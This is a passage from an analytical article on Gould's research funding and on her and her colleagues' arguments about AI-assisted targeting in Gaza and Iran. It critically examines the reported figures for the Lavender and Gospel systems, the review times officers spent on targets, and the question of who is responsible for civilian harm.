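In her doctoral thesis, *Keeping Our Humanity* (January 2026), Dorsey connects this legal work with the wider question of what makes military operations legitimate. She argues that protecting civilians is a strategic need as well as a legal duty, because operations depend on public support. One of her supervisors was Cedric Ryngaert, who had written with Gould about reconciliation in Uganda.

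In May 2026 Dorsey and Luke Moffett, a law professor at Queen's University Belfast, published the essay *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* on the website of West Point's Lieber Institute. Gould was not an author. Dorsey and Moffett use "warification" for the process by which activities, places and technologies outside armed conflict come to count as legitimate parts of it. They argue that AI can make more people and buildings look like targets. Even if each weapon hits what its operator aimed at, an army that attacks many more targets may kill more civilians.

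Their main example is the recent fighting in Iran, where they cite about 1,700 reported civilian deaths and an American claim to have generated 1,000 targets an hour. These figures cast doubt on the idea that precise weapons make war clean, but they do not show how many of the deaths followed from AI recommendations, or how many people a campaign of the same size would have killed without the software.

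### Who pays for the research

RAW and IRW both receive money from two Utrecht sources, IOS and UGlobe. In late November 2026, Utrecht University still listed the two programmes as ending on 1 January 2027, with no sign of an extension. Some of the work will continue, because two of Gould's projects have separate funding that runs beyond that date.

One project is "Assembling the Western Way of War: In Afghanistan and Beyond", which runs from June 2023 to January 2028. Gould leads it as a senior researcher at NIOD, an institute of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW). She and Arentze are investigating how and why the Dutch and NATO way of fighting changed between 2001 and 2021, including how it drew on Bosnia and Kosovo and influenced later wars such as those in Ukraine and Gaza. They plan to use archives, public sources and interviews in the Netherlands, allied countries,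 Afghanistan and its neighbours, and the project should result in a book.

The Dutch government commissioned this research through the KNAW, having promised an independent inquiry into its twenty years in Afghanistan in September 2021. *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (Hoekstra, Ollongren and colleagues, 2022) presented the proposed research brief to parliament the following June. NIOD runs the programme with the Netherlands Institute for Military History and lists nine substudies (NIOD, 2026). Utrecht describes Gould's as one of four large ones. Gould is therefore working on a history that the Dutch state has paid for while also criticising the state over Hawija. Her independence from the ministries and her access to their records are important to the result, though the funding gives her no obvious reason to be lenient.

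The other project, "Tracing the Realities of Algorithmic Warfare", runs from 2025 to 2029 on a grant that Gould and Hoijtink won from the Research Foundation Flanders (FWO). Utrecht University's *FWO Research Project grant* announces the award but doesn't give the amount. The grant funds a doctoral researcher in Antwerp, with Hoijtink as main supervisor and Gould as co-supervisor. Utrecht University's *PhD Position to Trace and Investigate the Realities of Algorithmic Warfare* lists an application deadline of 10 April 2025 and a planned start date of 1 September. The scholarship lasts two years and can be renewed for two more.

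Gould and Hoijtink plan fieldwork among technologically advanced militaries and in Ukraine and Gaza to follow the whole kill chain, from the companies that write the software to the civilians affected by its use. They also plan a virtual reality experience that shows the public who is responsible at each stage. The evidence will be hard to get. The LIMC study was possible because journalists had obtained the army's internal emails, and the researchers cannot count on a similar release from a military at war.

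The design also has a weakness, because it assumes that algorithms add to civilian harm. Gould and Hoijtink propose to investigate how the technology "leads to new and compounding forms of civilian harm", although they write in their project summary that nobody has yet systematically studied the impact of algorithms in warfare. Interviews with survivors can show what a strike did to them, as they did in Hawija. To find out whether software made the harm worse, the researchers would also need a comparison, such as with strikes the same army planned without it. When she and Hoijtink received the grant, Gould was already arguing publicly that AI was likely to increase civilian harm.

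## The argument about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

In December 2023, two months into the war in Gaza, Gould told the newspaper *De Telegraaf* that smarter technology leads to more civilian deaths. She made the case in detail with Linde Arentze and Marijn Hoijtink in an April 2024 article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. They argued that software lets the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) pick targets faster than people can properly check them, which increases the harm to civilians. Longer versions in Dutch followed in the weeklies *De Groene Amsterdammer* (24 July) and *Knack* (10 August).

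The three had also published "Dutch AI Start-Ups Will Soon Swarm the Ukraine Battlefield" on 26 March 2024. It is about Dutch drone companies rather than Gaza, but it bears on who is responsible for what military AI does. Klonowska (2026) cites it in *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, a University of Amsterdam thesis.

Gould continued to make the argument in 2025, including in Rense's podcast episode *Als burger gedood met AI* ("Killed by AI as a civilian"). In another podcast, Intelligence Explosion's *The Algorithmic Kill Chain*, she discussed technology companies and the American targeting programme Project Maven. Most of the 2026 media appearances on her staff page are about drones, Hawija and universities' ties with the military. But her warning that there is "nothing remote about remote warfare" appeared in the investigative outlet Follow the Money in May 2026.

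### What the three systems reportedly do

Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink took their evidence about Gaza from journalists' interviews with Israeli officers and did no fieldwork for the article. Yuval Abraham published the two main investigations in *+972 Magazine*, with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, on 30 November 2023 and 3 April 2024. The article refers to 13 Israeli officials in all. Six intelligence officers were the sources for the second investigation, according to Scoop's *Death By Algorithm*.

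The officers described three systems. Lavender reportedly estimates how likely a person is to belong to Hamas's armed wing. It draws on mass surveillance of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and looks for features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses. Gospel, also called Habsora, picks out buildings. Gould and her co-authors say it predicts which ones house militants, while Scoop describes a wider range of military structures. Where's Daddy? predicts when a listed person has come home.

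These systems cover the start of the kill chain, where an army identifies and locates targets. The officers said people still approved the targets, and the argument is about how meaningful that approval was.

The IDF denied the reports. It told *The Guardian* that it has "information management tools" to help its analysts but "does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives". The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since an army could describe a program that scores people in either way if an analyst makes the final decision. But *The Guardian* then published a video in which a senior official of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, talked about using machine learning as "magic powder" to help identify Hamas targets. The newspaper also confirmed that the unit's commander had written in 2021, under a pseudonym, that AI would remove the "human bottleneck" in both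 finding and approving targets. The denial is hard to reconcile with these statements. But both predate the war, so they are better evidence of the unit's abilities and aims than of how officers worked in Gaza after October 2023.

### More targets, less time to check them

The best-known claim in the argument is that AI raised Israel's number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. Gould and her co-authors attribute it to intelligence officers, and Gould said in a 2025 interview with Utrecht University that the increase happened during the Gaza war. Tech Brew instead attributes it to a former IDF chief of staff. This was Aviv Kochavi, who left the post in January 2023 and gave the figures in an interview later that year, before the Gaza war began. He was describing the eleven-day war of May 2021, in which the IDF first used Gospel, according to Gizmodo.

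So the figure doesn't measure the war that people now use it to describe. It also compares a yearly total from before the software with a daily rate in wartime, and Kochavi said the IDF attacked only about half of the new targets.

The later war offers better evidence. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the IDF bombed Gaza using a database of targets it had compiled over years. The database then ran low, and two people told reporters that AI refilled it fast enough for the campaign to continue without interruption, according to the NZ Herald. This directly supports the argument, because a shortage of targets might otherwise have slowed the bombing.

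The claim about review time rests on one officer, who said "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage" and that he had "zero added value as a human". In 2025 Gould made the stronger claim that Israeli officers "had just 20 seconds" to verify the information and decide. The officer was describing his own habit, not a time limit, and "at this stage" leaves open whether somebody else checked the target later. But other officers probably worked this way too. Serhan (2024), in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare Norm*, reported that officers sometimes deferred to the programs. The commander's complaint about a human bottleneck also suggests that the unit wanted to save time on approvals.

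### 37,000 names and a 90 per cent accuracy rate

Two other figures give an idea of the scale. At its peak, Lavender had reportedly marked 37,000 people as potential targets. Early in the war, the IDF checked several hundred of its names by hand and reportedly found that 90 per cent were right. Combined with the officer's 20 seconds, this gives:

- 37,000 names × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours of review.
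- 37,000 names × 10 per cent = 3,700 wrong names.

Ten officers working eight-hour days could have done those 206 hours of review in under three days. The calculation assumes that officers checked every name exactly once, all as quickly as the officer who gave the interview.

The second result assumes that the IDF checked a random sample and that the error rate held for the whole list. If the sample had 300 names, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent through sampling error alone, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 names. In a radio interview summarised by Utrecht University, Hoijtink said that Israeli intelligence says it tested the system only once and that nobody can verify the result.

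Neither result is a count of deaths, because the IDF did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. Gould and her co-authors obscure this when they write of "37,000 life-and-death decisions". The 3,700 also do not include people who died because they were near a correctly identified fighter. Since human analysts make mistakes too, we can't tell from the 10 per cent whether Lavender was worse than the methods it replaced.

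Even a correct name can lead to a strike on the wrong person. The IDF still had to find the man it had listed, and according to the headline in *Knack*, when the bomb falls, you know only that the phone was hit, not who was holding it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a similar point in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, which covers a report her institute published with Airwars in August 2026. She says that armies chain together several algorithms, each with its own flaws, that build on one another's output. If one system were right about 90 per cent of names and another about 90 per cent of locations, and their errors were unrelated, both would be right only 81 per cent of the time.

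Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink mainly argue that any accuracy rate that sounds reasonably high encourages officers to trust the machine. One officer said that even without being sure about a particular target, "you know that statistically it's fine. So you go for it." This is a mistake, because an average is little help in judging whether the next person on the list is a fighter. Hoijtink stresses that Israel is obliged to verify its targets.

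But a high accuracy score may matter less than the pressure to move quickly. Project Maven identified objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time in American military tests as of 2024, according to Tech Brew. The United States has since used it in the war with Iran, though the software may have improved by then.

### Surveillance and "psychic imprisonment"

Gould wants to look beyond the number of dead, as she did in her work on Hawija. The article in The Conversation describes Shorouk al-Rantisi, whom rescuers reportedly pulled from the rubble after an airstrike on the Jabalia refugee camp. She waited 12 days for an operation, had no painkillers, and then had to tend her wounds in another camp without running water. Her case illustrates the article's point that harms compound each other, though the article doesn't show that software chose the target of that strike.

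Their more original claim is that the war itself can make civilians look like fighters. People who flee their homes change address often, and some give their phones to relatives. Lavender reportedly treats this behaviour as suspicious. If that is right, its error rate probably rose as more people fled, and a check done in the first weeks of the war would have missed the increase.

Software can also harm people without a strike. The poet Mosab Abu Toha said Israeli soldiers arrested and tortured him at a checkpoint as he fled. *The New York Times* later reported that the IDF's facial recognition had wrongly identified him and hundreds of other Palestinians as Hamas.

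Gould and her co-authors use the term "psychic imprisonment" for the state of mind that such surveillance creates. People know that the army is constantly watching them but not which features or behaviour might make them a target, so they can't work out how to stay safe. The surveillance has since gone further. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) describes a reported language model, similar to ChatGPT, that Unit 8200 trained on Palestinians' Arabic conversations.

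The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) describes how Ali, an IT technician, was uploading files through a VPN on a Gaza City rooftop, where he had gone for a better signal, when a drone came close and a blast threw him off his chair. Gould's point is that someone in his position can't know whether software picked him out, but that uncertainty also makes his experience weak evidence about AI. People might fear a drone overhead just as much if a human analyst had sent it. Gould said in 2025 that she would explore the question further, and the fieldwork she and Hoijtink have planned would let her ask people in Gaza what they know about these systems and whether the systems have changed how they behave.

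### Who is responsible

The best first-hand evidence for Gould's claim that AI blurs responsibility comes from the Dutch start-ups text, which draws on her research with Arentze and Hoijtink into Project SPEAR. The Dutch defence ministry began the project in 2019 to develop autonomous drone swarms. One entrepreneur in the project told them in 2022, "I do not want the drones we deliver to be weaponized". When they asked how much control the company had over that, the entrepreneur was "not entirely sure". The ministry had assured hesitant companies that it would also use their technology for purposes other than combat. Avalor AI, which grew out of the project, later agreed to supply its software for Ukrainian drones.

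In Gaza, responsibility may be easier to trace than Gould suggests. The officer who said that the results were "statistically" fine was explaining what he called "the protocol". If he was right, someone senior had decided that an average accuracy rate was good enough. The public doesn't know who that was, more because of military secrecy than because of the software.

### Would as many people have died without AI?

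By the summer of 2024, the war had killed 39,324 people in Gaza and injured 90,830, according to Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones*, a summary of the articles in *De Groene Amsterdammer* and *Knack*. By October 2025, the number of dead had passed 67,000, more than 20,000 of them children, Gizmodo reported. The Utrecht summary attributes the earlier toll to an "AI-driven war", which goes too far because the totals don't separate people killed in strikes that software had suggested from everyone else.

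Supporters of military AI argue that it can save civilians by making attacks more precise. In principle, software could help analysts check a name against other records, or warn them that a building is full of families. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written about nine months into the war, Noah Sylvia accepted that AI could improve targeting but judged that Israel had used it more for speed than for accuracy.

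Gould calls the claim that AI reduces civilian deaths "highly questionable" because in practice AI speeds up the kill chain. Civilian deaths depend on how many strikes an army carries out and how many civilians die in each. If better information halved the deaths per strike but the army struck three times as often, deaths would still rise by half. Gould suggests such an increase is inevitable, but commanders could use the time software saves to check each target more carefully.

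Human decisions, rather than software, may have driven the deaths. Israeli commanders reportedly loosened the criteria for whom the IDF could kill in their homes and raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept in a strike. According to Noon Post, they sometimes allowed hundreds of civilian deaths to kill one important target. An opinion piece in Common Dreams likewise blames the people operating the systems for building heavy civilian losses into their standard procedure. Israel also had Gospel during the 2021 war, which killed about 250 people in Gaza. The later war was far longer and had different aims and rules, so the software alone can't explain the difference in deaths.

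Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink don't deny that people made these choices, but they argue that software changes how people choose, because it makes targets look objective and reduces the officer's role to "rubber stamping". This argument is close to the assemblage approach of Gould's earlier work. It is a reasonable reply to anyone who treats the software as a neutral tool, but it leaves open how much of the killing AI made possible. GRIP (2025), a Brussels research group on peace and security, thinks that the destruction might have been the same without AI and that it is impossible to know. That is probably too pessimistic about what can be known, since the account of the dwindling target list offers some evidence of what would have happened. Without Gospel, the IDF would have had to slow down, find more analysts or bomb with even less information. The last option could have killed more civilians.

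The same difficulty has come up again in Iran. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guards base, and Iran says at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes how the strike drew attention to concerns about AI-supported targeting. But an army's use of such software doesn't establish that the software chose a particular building.

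The rules that commanders set also limit what a human in the loop can achieve. If an officer had spent an hour on a name and correctly concluded that the man was a Hamas fighter at home with his family, the officer could still have approved the strike under the reported rules. A longer review might have saved people whom Lavender had listed by mistake, but not the families of those it had listed correctly.
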